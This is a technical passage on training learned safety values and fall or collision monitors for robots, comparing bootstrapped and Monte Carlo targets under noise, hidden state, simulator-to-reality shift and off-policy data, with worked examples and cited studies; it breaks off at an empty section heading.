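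Taking the lower of two critics' estimates does its harm in the states that most need an alarm, those leading to a violation. There, the correct bootstrapped estimate lies far above the recorded signals, so the maximum passes on errors in both directions. These errors would cancel on average, but taking the lower estimate pulls the value down. If the two critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lower estimate is on average 0.011 too low. For a violation 50 steps ahead, one-step targets apply this reduction 50 times, and the value ends up about 0.44 too low even after allowing for δ = 0.99. At λ = 0.99, information about the violation passes through a bootstrapped estimate only about once in every two cases over that distance, and the loss is about 0.005. The real losses should be smaller because both critics train on the same targets and so share some of their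 errors, but the lower-of-two rule still adds far more misses at short horizons than at long ones.

Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates also doesn't remove the bias from noisy signals. Both critics learn from the same recordings, so they arrive at nearly the same inflated value, and the lower estimate is still inflated.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) study policies that must keep their expected costs within a limit. They point out that a policy trying to reduce its costs favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. For two standard algorithms, they compared the critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that the critics consistently underestimated costs during training. The policies therefore explored dangerous states that looked safe. Estimating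 a safety value for a fixed policy doesn't involve choosing between actions, so it doesn't have this particular bias unless someone introduces one by using the lower critic's estimate.

Designers of safety systems disagree about whether to use the lower or the higher of two critics' estimates. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses the lower estimate from two safety critics in its TD(λ) targets, with the stated aim of preventing overestimation. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains four cost critics, draws two at random for each target and keeps the higher estimate, so that one low estimate cannot make an action look safe.

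*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, after finding that bootstrapping passes underestimates on to other states, where they accumulate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the mean of several critics plus a multiple of their standard deviation. It argues that a reward critic can be wrong about the level of its estimates as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas an error in the level of a cost can make a policy unsafe. The level of a safety value matters too, because an alarm compares it with a fixed threshold. However, a higher estimate also makes the system reject some safe behaviour.

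### When different states look alike

An observation may leave out something that decides whether the robot will fall. Suppose someone pushes the robot, and one push in four is hard. The reading at impact shows whether the push was hard, but the next ten readings are the same either way. After that, the robot falls if the push was hard, with a worst signal of +1.0, and recovers if it was gentle, with a worst signal of −0.6.

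During the ten identical readings, a model without memory can do no better than predict the average, −0.2. At the moment of impact it could do better, because the reading shows which push it was. A Monte Carlo target gives the hard push its correct value of +1.0. A one-step target takes its value from the next reading, where both pushes look the same, so it gives the hard push −0.2. A model trained on the one-step target therefore fails to predict the fall, even though the fall is certain and the reading at impact is enough to predict it.

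A longer target helps if it extends past the identical readings. A random horizon does so with probability λ¹⁰, so the value of the hard push, ignoring δ, is −0.2 + 1.2λ¹⁰. This is still −0.20 at λ = 0.5, but +0.52 at λ = 0.95 and +0.89 at λ = 0.99. These values are fixed points, so the shortfall is asymptotic bias.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) gives the general theory for sums of rewards. Its example is a T-shaped maze. An agent starts on a blue or red square with equal probability and walks down a corridor of identical squares to a junction. The starting colour determines whether the reward lies up or down, but the agent observes only the colour of its current square.

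Suppose the agent goes up two-thirds of the time, as in one of their tests, and that up is correct after a blue start. It then earns the reward with probability 2/3 from blue and 1/3 from red, and Monte Carlo learning finds both values. One-step learning treats the junction as a single state with a success rate of 1/2 and passes that value back along the corridor, so both starting squares end up with 1/2.

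Allen and colleagues prove that one-step learning computes the correct values for a different process, in which the hidden part of the state is redrawn at random at every step. The chance of drawing each hidden state equals how often it accompanies the current observation. In the maze, the agent would in effect forget its starting colour and have a new one drawn at the junction. Monte Carlo learning follows the real process and averages over hidden states only once, at the observation whose value it estimates. Between these two methods, TD(λ) acts as though each step kept the true hidden state with probability λ and redrew it otherwise. This is why the memory of the robot's hard push lasts through ten identical readings with probability λ¹⁰.

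The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the values learned at two settings of λ. For sums of rewards, it is zero whenever the observations contain everything needed to predict the future. If it is nonzero for one policy, it is nonzero for almost all policies. In the T-maze, it grew as Allen and colleagues made more of the squares look alike.

The discrepancy can also be zero when something important is hidden. In one example, an agent sees two colours in turn, and the correct exit depends on whether they match. Every observation has an average reward of zero at any λ, so the discrepancy is zero. Adding one bit of randomly initialized memory almost always made it nonzero.

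The discrepancy can also be used in training. Allen and colleagues trained an agent with recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next, to reduce the difference between two value estimates as well as to earn rewards. Over 30 runs per task, it outperformed the same agent without the extra objective in all four of their large test problems, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors. For safety values, the discrepancy is a less direct sign of hidden state, because the random dropping and the maximum can make the fixed points differ even when the network observes the full state.

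State can be hidden because a network ignores it, as well as because a sensor is missing. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on training policies, treats a feature the network ignores as effectively unobserved, and it traces the preference for Monte Carlo or multi-step targets in such settings to work from 1994. A small network trained on complete simulator data can therefore have the same problem as a robot with a missing sensor. Chen and colleagues' physical robot also lacks a reliable measurement of its own forward speed, and they give its policy the last five frames of readings, which cover a tenth of a second.

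### How far learning can go wrong

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem simple enough that the damage can be calculated exactly. A controller has to keep an object's speed near zero while a varying push that the controller can't observe moves the object. The controller applies a force equal to −k times the speed. A larger gain k keeps the speed closer to zero but uses more force, and the penalty at each moment is the square of the speed plus the square of the force.

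A controller that used all past readings optimally would have an average cost of 0.1989. The best controller that reacts only to the current speed has k = 1.649 and an average cost of 0.2196, which is 10.4% higher. The hidden push therefore only slightly limits how well a memoryless controller can perform.

Gözel then lets an actor-critic algorithm choose the gain. The critic estimates future costs from the speed, and the actor changes k to reduce them. With one-step targets, learning settles at k = 24.79, where the cost is 0.2964, 35% above that of the best controller available to the algorithm. The critic can represent the true value function exactly, so the excess cost isn't due to a lack of capacity.

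The cause is a balance between the control force and the hidden push. Once the system settles, the typical size of the speed stays constant, so the push must restore on average as much motion as the control removes. From the speed alone, high speeds seem to persist almost as if the object were uncontrolled. A one-step critic therefore predicts that a high speed now will lead to high costs later. Its estimate of the cost rises with the square of the speed, and at the best gain the coefficient is 16.7 instead of the correct 1.11. The actor responds by raising the gain. But the same balance holds at higher gains, so the false prediction persists until the cost of the control force outweighs it.

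These results describe the average direction of the updates, and Gözel does not prove that an actual training run ends at k = 24.79. Six simulated runs started at the best gain, and all moved away from it, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

Lengthening the bootstrap horizon removes the problem, but most of the improvement comes within a narrow range of λ. At λ = 0.9 the cost is still 0.2921. The excess over the best available controller falls to half its original size at λ = 0.985 and to 1.5% at λ = 0.99. At λ = 0.999 the cost is 0.2198, which is nearly optimal. A designer who tried only λ = 0, 0.5 and 0.9 would conclude that the horizon hardly matters.

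The horizon at which the change occurs depends on how long the hidden push lasts. Across the settings Gözel examined, the halfway point came when the average horizon was 1.9 to 3.4 times the push's correlation time, which measures how long its values stay correlated with earlier ones. At λ = 0.97, the excess cost is 29.6% for a push with a correlation time of 20 steps but only 3.9% for one with a correlation time of 10. A λ that is adequate for one machine can therefore be a poor choice for another. This comparison is a prediction from the equations, and Gözel has not yet tested it with neural networks.

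Gözel tested the effect of λ with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training neural-network policies, in runs of 10 million steps with five random seeds per setting. The median cost was 0.3175 at λ = 0.9, even higher than the equations predict, and 0.2338 at λ = 0.99.

Other networks received the last 32 speed readings, which contain enough information to estimate the push. Their median costs were almost the same, 0.3165 and 0.2265, and no run at any setting beat the best memoryless controller. Giving a network past readings evidently does not ensure that it uses them. Gözel reports that an earlier implementation did benefit from the extra readings in a shorter run at λ = 0.9, and has not found out why the results differ. The experiments did not include recurrent networks, which Allen and colleagues used successfully.

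Another possible explanation for the PPO policies' failure at λ = 0.9 was that they stopped exploring late in training. Gözel tested this by fixing the amount of exploration, and predicted that doing so would preserve the good solution. None of the five runs at λ = 0.9 kept it, compared with four of five at λ = 0.99.

### What carries over to safety values

Gözel's costs are sums and the algorithm changes the policy, whereas a safety value estimates a maximum for a fixed policy. In a monitor, no actor follows the critic's mistakes, so the 35% figure has no direct counterpart. The underlying error still occurs, as the example of the two pushes shows. It arises when a target takes its value from an observation that several hidden states share, whether the target then adds to that value or takes a maximum. The advice to compare the horizon with the duration of the hidden state should also apply,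 though nobody has established the factor of 1.9 to 3.4 for maxima.

For a maximum, the error can go in either direction. Suppose half of all readings come from a robot on a firm floor, where it never falls, and half from one on a slippery floor, where it has a 1% chance of falling at each step. If the readings from the two floors look the same, the correct average of the worst signals is 0, halfway between −1 (no fall) and +1 (a fall). One-step learning in effect picks a new floor at random at every step, so the robot faces a 0.5% risk at each step for ever. Without the random dropping, its value therefore rises to +1, as if every robot were certain to fall. With δ = 0.99, the dropping more than cancels this effect, and the value is about −0.3. Because two errors of opposite sign can offset each other, reducing one of them may make the alarm worse.

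Long horizons can't supply information that the observations lack. During the ten identical readings after a push, the Monte Carlo value of −0.2 is the right average but wrong for both robots. Safety filters that work from compressed camera images face a severe form of this problem. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) explains that these filters assume the compressed description, or latent state, contains the features that matter for safety. When it doesn't, a safe and an unsafe situation can receive the same description. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter calibrated to accept few failures must then reject the safe situation too. Similarly, a lower alarm threshold would catch the robot that is about to fall after a hard push, but it would also raise an alarm after every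 gentle push.

### The case for bootstrapping

Textbooks give a good reason to accept some of these errors. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) motivates one-step targets by noting that complete returns are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes the high variance of Monte Carlo estimates to the many random rewards summed in each return. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) proves that this variance is the sum of the variances of segments of the trajectory.

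Part of this argument fails for safety values, because noise doesn't accumulate in a maximum as it does in a sum. If each of 100 signals has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of their sum is 10σ, while that of their maximum is 0.43σ, less than that of a single signal. Sensor noise therefore biases long safety targets rather than making them vary widely.

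The remaining variance comes from events that really are uncertain, such as whether the robot catches itself. For the robot that falls one time in four, Monte Carlo targets have a standard deviation of 0.69. Bootstrapping can reduce the resulting error by combining evidence from different recordings.

Suppose 100 recordings begin in 25 different postures, four in each, and all pass through the same 18-degree lean, after which one robot in four falls. A Monte Carlo estimate for each starting posture uses only four recordings, so it wrongly comes out positive about 26% of the time, as in the earlier example of four runs. A one-step target passes back the value of the shared lean, which is estimated from all 100 recordings, so its variance is 25 times smaller and it comes out positive in well under 1% of cases.

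In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) generalize this result to sums of rewards. With enough data, the squared error of the bootstrapped estimate divided by that of the Monte Carlo estimate equals a quantity they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. This ratio is small, meaning bootstrapping is much more accurate, when trajectories from many starting points pass through the same states. If the trajectories never share states, bootstrapping has no such advantage.

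One-step learning reduces variance by treating recordings that reach the same observation as interchangeable. This yields 25 times as much evidence for each posture if the 18-degree lean really is one physical state. But if some of the robots have a damaged ankle that the sensors don't show, it wrongly pools their recordings with those of healthy robots. To judge the benefit of a short horizon, a designer therefore needs to know whether states that look alike also have the same future, as well as how much data there is.

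Pooling is most valuable when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability of one in a thousand to within 10% takes about 100,000 complete runs if we simply count failures. If the failure requires three stages in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, about 2,700 short recordings of each stage would give the same accuracy. This assumes that the observations show clearly when one stage ends and the next begins. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) provides theoretical support for bootstrapping in such problems. Its result concerns probabilities, so it applies most directly to safety values trained on a signal of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

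Chen and colleagues recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps each, about two million steps in all, and disturbed the robots at the start of every episode to produce enough failures. With this much data, variance was probably a minor drawback of long horizons. It would matter more to a team with data from a few dozen falls of a real robot.

### Experiments with noisy rewards and difficult observations

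The most thorough experimental comparison of short and long targets under such conditions is older and uses sums of rewards. In *TD or not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect health kits in a three-dimensional maze, changing one feature of the task at a time. They compared bootstrapped targets of 5 and 20 steps with a Monte Carlo method that sums rewards over a fixed period of up to 32 steps and ignores later ones.

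With a reward of 1 for each health kit, the Monte Carlo method and the 20-step methods scored within 4% of one another. A second reward, the change in the agent's health, is noisier because health drops only at every eighth step and a kit adds less when health is already high. With this reward, the Monte Carlo method stayed within 1% of its earlier score. The bootstrapped methods' scores fell significantly, and those of the 5-step versions fell the most.

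The best target also depended on how the agents perceived the maze. When they received a simple grid with exact coordinates, 5-step targets did better than 20-step or Monte Carlo targets. When they received only the current camera image, with wall textures that changed between episodes, Monte Carlo targets did best. This fits the theory of lookalike states, because an image of one corridor shows little of the maze. Amiranashvili and colleagues favour a different explanation, that a network learns to interpret images better from recorded outcomes than from its own early guesses. As evidence, they trained the image-processing layers of a network with each method, froze them, and retrained the rest to play a shooting game. Agents with layers from Monte Carlo training averaged 31.8 and 35.2 kills, compared with 18.0 and 19.9 for agents with layers from 20-step training.

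Among the bootstrapped methods, 20 steps gave the best results. Performance declined at longer settings, which the paper attributes to the variance of long sums. The Monte Carlo method also did badly when the only reward came at the end of an episode, scoring 43.3 against 75.9 for 20-step targets. A fall is a similar single event, and a target with a fixed cutoff can reflect it only in the last few steps before it happens.

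These results support long targets when observations are incomplete, but the noisy-reward experiment is weak evidence about noisy safety signals. Random errors in a sum can cancel, whereas a maximum selects the largest error, so the advantage of Monte Carlo targets could become a disadvantage. This would be easy to test directly in a simulator. Researchers could add known noise to the safety signals in one copy of a data set and to the observations in another, train safety values on each copy at several horizons, and measure misses and false alarms against the clean recordings.

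## When deployment differs from training

Chen and colleagues trained their safety values in a simulator and then applied them to recordings of a physical robot. A 100-step target requires the simulator to be accurate for 100 consecutive steps rather than one, and a single slip of the foot can change the rest of the robot's trajectory. Single targets with long horizons are therefore much more vulnerable to distribution shift than those with short horizons, but the difference is much smaller for the final trained value.

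### How far a single target can move

Suppose the real robot's next state differs from the simulated one with probability at most ε at each step. Formally, ε is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that after t steps the two distributions of states still overlap by at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, because each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the existing overlap. Older proofs added up the errors. For 200 steps at ε = 0.01, adding gives a bound of 2 on the distance between the distributions, twice the largest possible value, while the overlap argument gives 0.87.

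The same argument works for whole stretches of trajectory, which is what a maximum requires. With probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the n steps behind a target go the same way in both worlds. If they don't, the target can change by at most the full range of the signal, which is 2 for a balance signal between −1 and +1. The average n-step target therefore changes by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ of the range. Averaged over the geometric horizons of λ-Reachability, this becomes

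ε / (1 − λ(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.01 for λ = 0 and 0.50 for λ = 0.99, a fifty-fold difference.

### The model's estimate carries the shift too

That calculation treats the bootstrapped estimate as fixed, but the estimate also comes from the simulator.

Let D be the largest gap, as a share of the range, between the fixed point in the simulator and the one the same algorithm would reach on real recordings. If the n steps go differently in the two worlds, the target can change by the whole range. If they go the same way, it changes only when the algorithm keeps the estimate, and then by at most D. Together,

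D ≤ ε / (1 − λ(1 − ε)) + E[(δ(1 − ε))ⁿ] · D.

Working out the average over n and solving for D gives

D ≤ [ε / (1 − λ(1 − ε))] · [1 − λδ(1 − ε)] / [1 − δ(1 − ε)].

The table shows both bounds for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.99. The last column gives the average number of future steps the fixed point depends on, which is 1/(1 − δ) + λ/(1 − λ). This is the average length of the chain that runs from a target to the estimate it contains, then to the target behind that estimate, and so on until the algorithm drops an estimate.

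| λ | Mean horizon | Bound for one target | Bound for the fixed point | Average steps behind the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 101 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 119 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 199 |

Once training has converged, the fifty-fold difference shrinks to a factor of 1.5. If every step differs with probability exactly ε, the bound for the fixed point is the probability that training and deployment differ at least once along the chain. A value's exposure to shift therefore depends much more on its effective look-ahead than on the horizon of any one target. One-step targets with δ = 0.999, whose alarm reaches back 692 steps, have a bound of 0.91, which is worse than the bound for λ = 0.99 with δ = 0.99.

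Stopping training early lowers the bound. It is 0.09 after 10 rounds of one-step backups, roughly where the simulation runs of Chen and colleagues seem to have stopped, and 0.32 after 50. An undertrained one-step value is robust because it accounts for only the next few steps, which also makes its warnings late.

### Worse than the simulator, or better

These are upper bounds because they assume that every difference between the worlds turns the safest possible outcome into the worst, or the reverse. Most differences change the outcome far less, but an example adapted from Lobel and Parr nearly reaches the bounds. In the simulator, an upright robot never falls. In reality, it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and stays down once it falls. Training in the simulator gives a value of −1 at every λ. Training on real recordings would give about 0 at λ = 0 and +0.5 at λ = 0.99, so the gaps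 are 0.50 and 0.75 of the range, which match the bounds to two decimals.

The bound compares two learned values, so it doesn't measure how far either is from the true value. In the example, the real robot is certain to fall eventually, so its true safety value is +1. The value from the simulator is −1 at every horizon, so a short horizon offers no protection against this error.

In the reverse case, the simulated robot falls and the real one never does. One-step training in the simulator gives a value just below zero, which raises no alarm, while λ = 0.99 gives +0.5 and a false alarm. The short horizon is more accurate in deployment here because its bias towards "safe" happens to match the real robot's behaviour. In these two examples, a short horizon helps when reality is safer than the simulator but makes no difference when reality is more dangerous, which is the case a designer should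 worry about more.

Lobel and Parr's bound for sums of rewards has a similar form. In their example the shift acts like extra discounting, just as ε appears alongside δ in the formula above. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the classical bound, known as the simulation lemma, allows an error of 99 in a value that can't exceed 100. Their bound is 49.75, and no smaller bound holds in general. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress must come from training simulators towards a better objective, rather than from tighter analysis of the gap.

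ε is the weak point of all these bounds for physical machines, because it counts every difference, however small. If the next state has Gaussian noise along one dimension, a systematic shift of one fortieth of a standard deviation makes ε = 0.01. If nothing is random, the slightest change in friction makes ε = 1, and the bounds rule nothing out. How much a small difference matters depends on whether it grows over time.

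### Sensor errors that appear only in deployment

A value network trained on exact simulator readings may receive noisy ones on the robot. For balance, the inputs used by Chen and colleagues include the body's angular velocity and the direction of gravity. An error in one reading enters the network once, but a network that has learned to predict an event a second away relies on how that reading would develop over that second.

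Consider a rigid body that tips over with no control, like a broom balanced on its end. If its tilt is θ and its angular velocity ω, then for small angles its tilt after T seconds is

θ cosh(T/τ) + ωτ sinh(T/τ).

The time constant τ is √(h/g), where h is the height of the body's centre of mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. For a height of about 0.7 m, close to the standing height of the humanoid's pelvis, τ is 0.27 s. Once T is well above τ, both functions grow by a factor of 2.7 every 0.27 s.

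Suppose the sensor misreads the angular velocity by 0.1 rad/s, or about 6 degrees per second. The predicted tilt is then wrong by 0.02 rad at 0.2 s, 0.08 rad at 0.5 s and 0.55 rad at 1 s. The robot counts as fallen at 0.79 rad (45 degrees), so the error is negligible for a prediction 0.2 s ahead but covers 70% of the distance to the threshold for a prediction one second ahead. An error of one degree in the tilt itself grows to 20 degrees in the same second. (The formula slightly overstates the growth at large angles.)

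### How feedback limits the growth

A working controller counteracts this growth. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022), which presents a method for training safety controllers against an adversary, models the deviation from a planned path at each step as a matrix times the previous deviation, plus new disturbances. Feedback changes that matrix, so deviations that would grow without control can shrink with it.

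In the falling-body model, a standing robot can shift the pressure under its feet, which amounts to subtracting a correction u from the tilt and makes the angular acceleration (θ − u)/τ². If the controller sets u to 2(θ + ωτ), two robots that start with angular velocities 0.1 rad/s apart never differ in tilt by more than 0.01 rad. After one second they differ by about 0.002 rad, compared with 0.55 rad without the correction. If the sensor keeps misreading the velocity by 0.1 rad/s, the controller acts on the wrong reading, but the only result is a steady lean of 3 degrees.

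The robot's feet are short, however, which limits the correction. Without taking a step, the robot can recover only while θ + ωτ stays below that limit. If the limit is 0.12 rad, a robot with a tilt of 0.05 rad and an angular velocity of 0.2 rad/s can recover, because the sum is 0.104 rad. But if the sensor reads 0.3 rad/s, the sum appears to be 0.131 rad, and even a perfect safety value would raise a false alarm. A velocity reading that is too low could hide a real fall.

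An error of 0.1 rad/s can change whether a state is judged recoverable only if the state is within 0.027 rad of the limit. Most states lie further away, so the twenty-fold growth in the uncontrolled case exaggerates the problem. But the states close to the limit are important for early warning, because falls from just past it are slower. Even with full correction, a robot 0.1 rad past the limit reaches 45 degrees in about 0.7 s, while one only 0.01 rad past it takes about 1.3 s. The falls that leave the most time for a warning are therefore also the easiest to miss because of a small sensor error.

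Chen and colleagues suggest that long horizons did worse in their balance test on the physical robot because values trained with them rely on predictable future trajectories, which are rare in practice. The calculation supports part of this argument, but it applies to any value with a long effective look-ahead, whether that comes from long targets or from many rounds of short ones.

### From simulation to a physical robot

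*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) is one of the most direct tests of learned safety values under both training and deployment conditions. A Unitree G1, the same robot model that Chen and colleagues used, had to walk to a goal without hitting plastic bins. A filter overrode its walking commands whenever a learned safety value fell below a threshold (in this study, low values mean danger). Li trained filters on camera images, on laser distance measurements (LiDAR) and on both, all with one-step discounted targets. The simulator displayed a reconstruction of the real laboratory made from videos.

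Li then tested the filters on the robot in ten arrangements, before and after further training on 157 recordings of the real robot. The table gives the success and collision rates.

| Filter input | Simulation: success / collision | Real robot: success / collision | Real robot after further training: success / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Camera | 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
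| LiDAR | 0.79 / 0.20 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.1 |
| Both | 0.79 / 0.18 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.1 |

The drop in success overstates the loss from transfer, because the real tests were harder. Li placed a bin directly in the robot's way every time, so the unfiltered robot always hit it, whereas in simulation it collided in only about half of the runs. A fairer measure is the share of collisions a filter prevents. From simulation to the real robot, this share rose from 59% to 70% with LiDAR and from 63% to 80% with both sensors, but fell from 39% to 20% with the camera alone. With ten trials per filter these figures are rough, but they suggest that distance measurements transferred well and images did not.

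The camera filter overrode the walking command in 49% of control steps on the real robot, compared with 23% in simulation, but the robot still hit the bin eight times out of ten. The filter may have intervened at the wrong moments or chosen poor evasive actions. Because the further training changed both the value and the evasive policy, the experiment can't separate their errors.

Studies of ordinary task values find the same kind of gap. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), an air hockey robot succeeded in 87% of attempts in simulation and 12% in reality. The value function from the simulator disagreed substantially with the real data, and training everything on those data at once quickly made the policy worse. The researchers first had to retrain the value function with the policy fixed. *SLowRL* (2026), which adapts legged robots to the real world, likewise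 finds that updating only the policy destabilizes learning, because a value function that still reflects the simulator gives misleading estimates of which actions are better.

Transfer does not always reduce safety. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot moved from simulation to a laboratory with the same layout. Over 500 real trials, its success rate was 90.0%, compared with 98.3% in simulation, but its safety rate was 99.2%, compared with 99.1%. Its training penalized the worst outcomes rather than the average, which left it wide safety margins. However, these figures measure how a cautious policy behaved, and they would be the same if a safety value for that policy had become less accurate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, warns of the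 reverse, where a robot on real hardware performs its task as well as before but its safety interventions come too late.

### When the sensors miss the hazard

Some of these losses occur without a simulator. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used 180 recordings of a real robot arm to train two safety filters, one on camera images and one on both camera and infrared images. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. In 20 trials each, the camera-only filter failed to lift the pan 85% of the time, and the filter with infrared lifted it every time.

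The camera-only model had learned to predict the wrong consequences. Its 16-step forecasts wrongly labelled 15% of the test samples unsafe, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one case it predicted that the wax would overheat even if the arm lifted the pan, so it predicted little benefit from lifting.

A third model received only camera images but had to reconstruct the infrared images during training. Its filter learned to lift the pan and did so in all 20 trials, but its margin was inaccurate, and the temperature at which it lifted the pan varied much more than for the filter with an infrared camera.

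In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A classifier could recognize with 99% accuracy, from the camera image, a spill that had already happened. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. With a touch sensor in the gripper, this happened only once. Sensors good enough to compute ℓ may therefore not be good enough to predict V.

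A safety value learned from images can be accurate when the images show the hazard and the training data cover the situations that arise. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on 2,000 simulated drives past a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. Their safety monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. To learn the value, they simulated new drives inside the learned model but stopped each one after 25 steps, or 1.25 s, so that it would not drift too far from the data. They caution that any assurance holds only within the model's representation of the world. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* cites a proof that a related type of filter keeps the true system safe if it leaves a margin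 proportional to the error of the learned dynamics.

### Training for a worse world

One response to an unknown shift is to train for the worst one that seems plausible. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, point out that a set of states that is safe without disturbances may not stay safe once they occur. They train an adversary to look for the most harmful disturbances while the safety policy learns to withstand them.

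In *ISAACS*, Hsu and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated race car with five state variables, again comparing the results with an exact solution. They exposed safety controllers to increasingly strong worst-case disturbances. Controllers trained with random disturbances or none at all soon lost much of their safety, while the controller trained against the strongest adversary came close to the exact solution.

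Adversarial training also changed which way the value erred. The learned value misclassified 1.4% of states as safe and 20.4% as unsafe, whereas false predictions of success were more common in the earlier lunar-lander and car experiments. The value was still not reliable enough to use alone. A filter that relied on its sign kept the car safe in 94% of runs from 395 starting states in which the task controller would have crashed but the safety controller could have avoided a crash. Another filter computed where the car could end up over the next 50 steps under every disturbance within the assumed limit. It kept the car safe in all of these runs, but it protects only against the differences from training that its designers allowed for.

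## When the data come from another policy

A safety value is defined for a particular policy, but a team that wants to judge a new controller may have recordings only of an older one or of a human operator. Those recordings show what happened after decisions that the new controller might not have made. A longer bootstrap horizon includes more of those decisions in each training target. A one-step target leaves them out, but it relies on the model's estimates for actions that may not appear in the data.

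### Old decisions inside the target

An action value, written Q(x, u), separates a decision from what follows it. For safety, it is the largest signal the system will meet if it takes action u in state x and then follows the judged policy. The n-step target for a recorded state and action is

yₜ = max( ℓₜ, …, ℓₜ₊ₙ₋₁, Q(xₜ₊ₙ, u′) ),

where u′ is the action that the judged policy would choose in state xₜ₊ₙ. The recorded action uₜ causes no error, because Q takes it as an input. But the old policy also chose the next n − 1 actions, and these determine the states that follow. With n = 1 there are no such actions.

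Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. The safety signal is 5 minus the distance to the obstacle in metres, so it is positive within 5 m and reaches +5 on impact. A careful human driver brakes at 50 m and stops with 10 m to spare, so the safety value is −5. A less careful controller brakes only at 30 m and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, so the value is +5.

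The table gives the targets for the moment when the car is 60 m away and nobody has braked yet. The readings are half a second apart, and we assume the model's estimate at the end of the recorded stretch is exactly right for the judged controller.

| Recorded driver | Judged controller | True value | One-step | Two-step | Three-step | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Late-braking | +5 | +5 | +5 | −2.5 | −5 |
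| Late-braking | Careful | −5 | −5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

After three steps, the careful driver has slowed to 15 m/s. Even the late-braking controller could stop from there, so the three-step target is negative, although the controller would have crashed if it had driven from the start. The Monte Carlo target measures only the human driver's safety. In the reverse case, a late-braking driver hands over to a careful controller too late to prevent a crash, and the target falsely marks a safe controller as unsafe. A careful driver's log produces misses, which are more harmful than false alarms, and ordinary driving logs come mostly from people who avoid crashes.

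The size of this bias depends on how often the policies disagree. Suppose they choose different actions with probability at most ε at each step. Let D be the largest gap, as a share of the signal's range, between the fixed point learned from the old recordings and the one that recordings of the judged policy would give. The overlap argument for changed dynamics then becomes

D ≤ E[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹] + E[δⁿ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹] · D.

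The exponent is n − 1 because the first action is an input. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, the bound is 0 at λ = 0, 0.34 at λ = 0.5, 0.57 at λ = 0.95 and 0.75 at λ = 0.99. Shortening the horizon helped little when the dynamics changed, because one-step targets already had a bound of 0.50. When the policy changes, one-step targets remove the bias completely, but a mean horizon of two steps (λ = 0.5) brings back almost half of the bound for λ = 0.99, because the old policy makes half of the decisions that the value depends on.

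### Actions missing from the log

The one-step bound of zero holds only if the model estimates Q(x, u′) correctly. In the car example, it must estimate the value of keeping speed at 50 m. The careful driver always braked there, so the network has to extrapolate from cases that all ended safely. It may well rate keeping speed as safe too, in which case the one-step target produces the same miss as a long one.

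The problem gets worse when the algorithm also searches for the safest action, because it then favours actions whose danger the network underestimates. A system that learns while operating would try such an action and detect the error. Offline reinforcement learning can't do this because it works from a fixed set of recordings.

Importance weighting, a classical alternative, keeps the long target but weights each recorded stretch by how probable its actions are under the judged policy compared with the driver. This works for a maximum as well as for a sum, because it changes only how much each stretch counts. But the weights for the individual actions are multiplied together, so if the judged policy is half as likely as the driver to take each of ten recorded actions, the stretch counts for 1/1,024 of its normal weight. A few well-matched stretches then dominate the estimate. Ghanem and Ghogho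 (2026) add, in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, that many modern robot policies can't readily supply the probabilities the weights require.

### Why long horizons have helped

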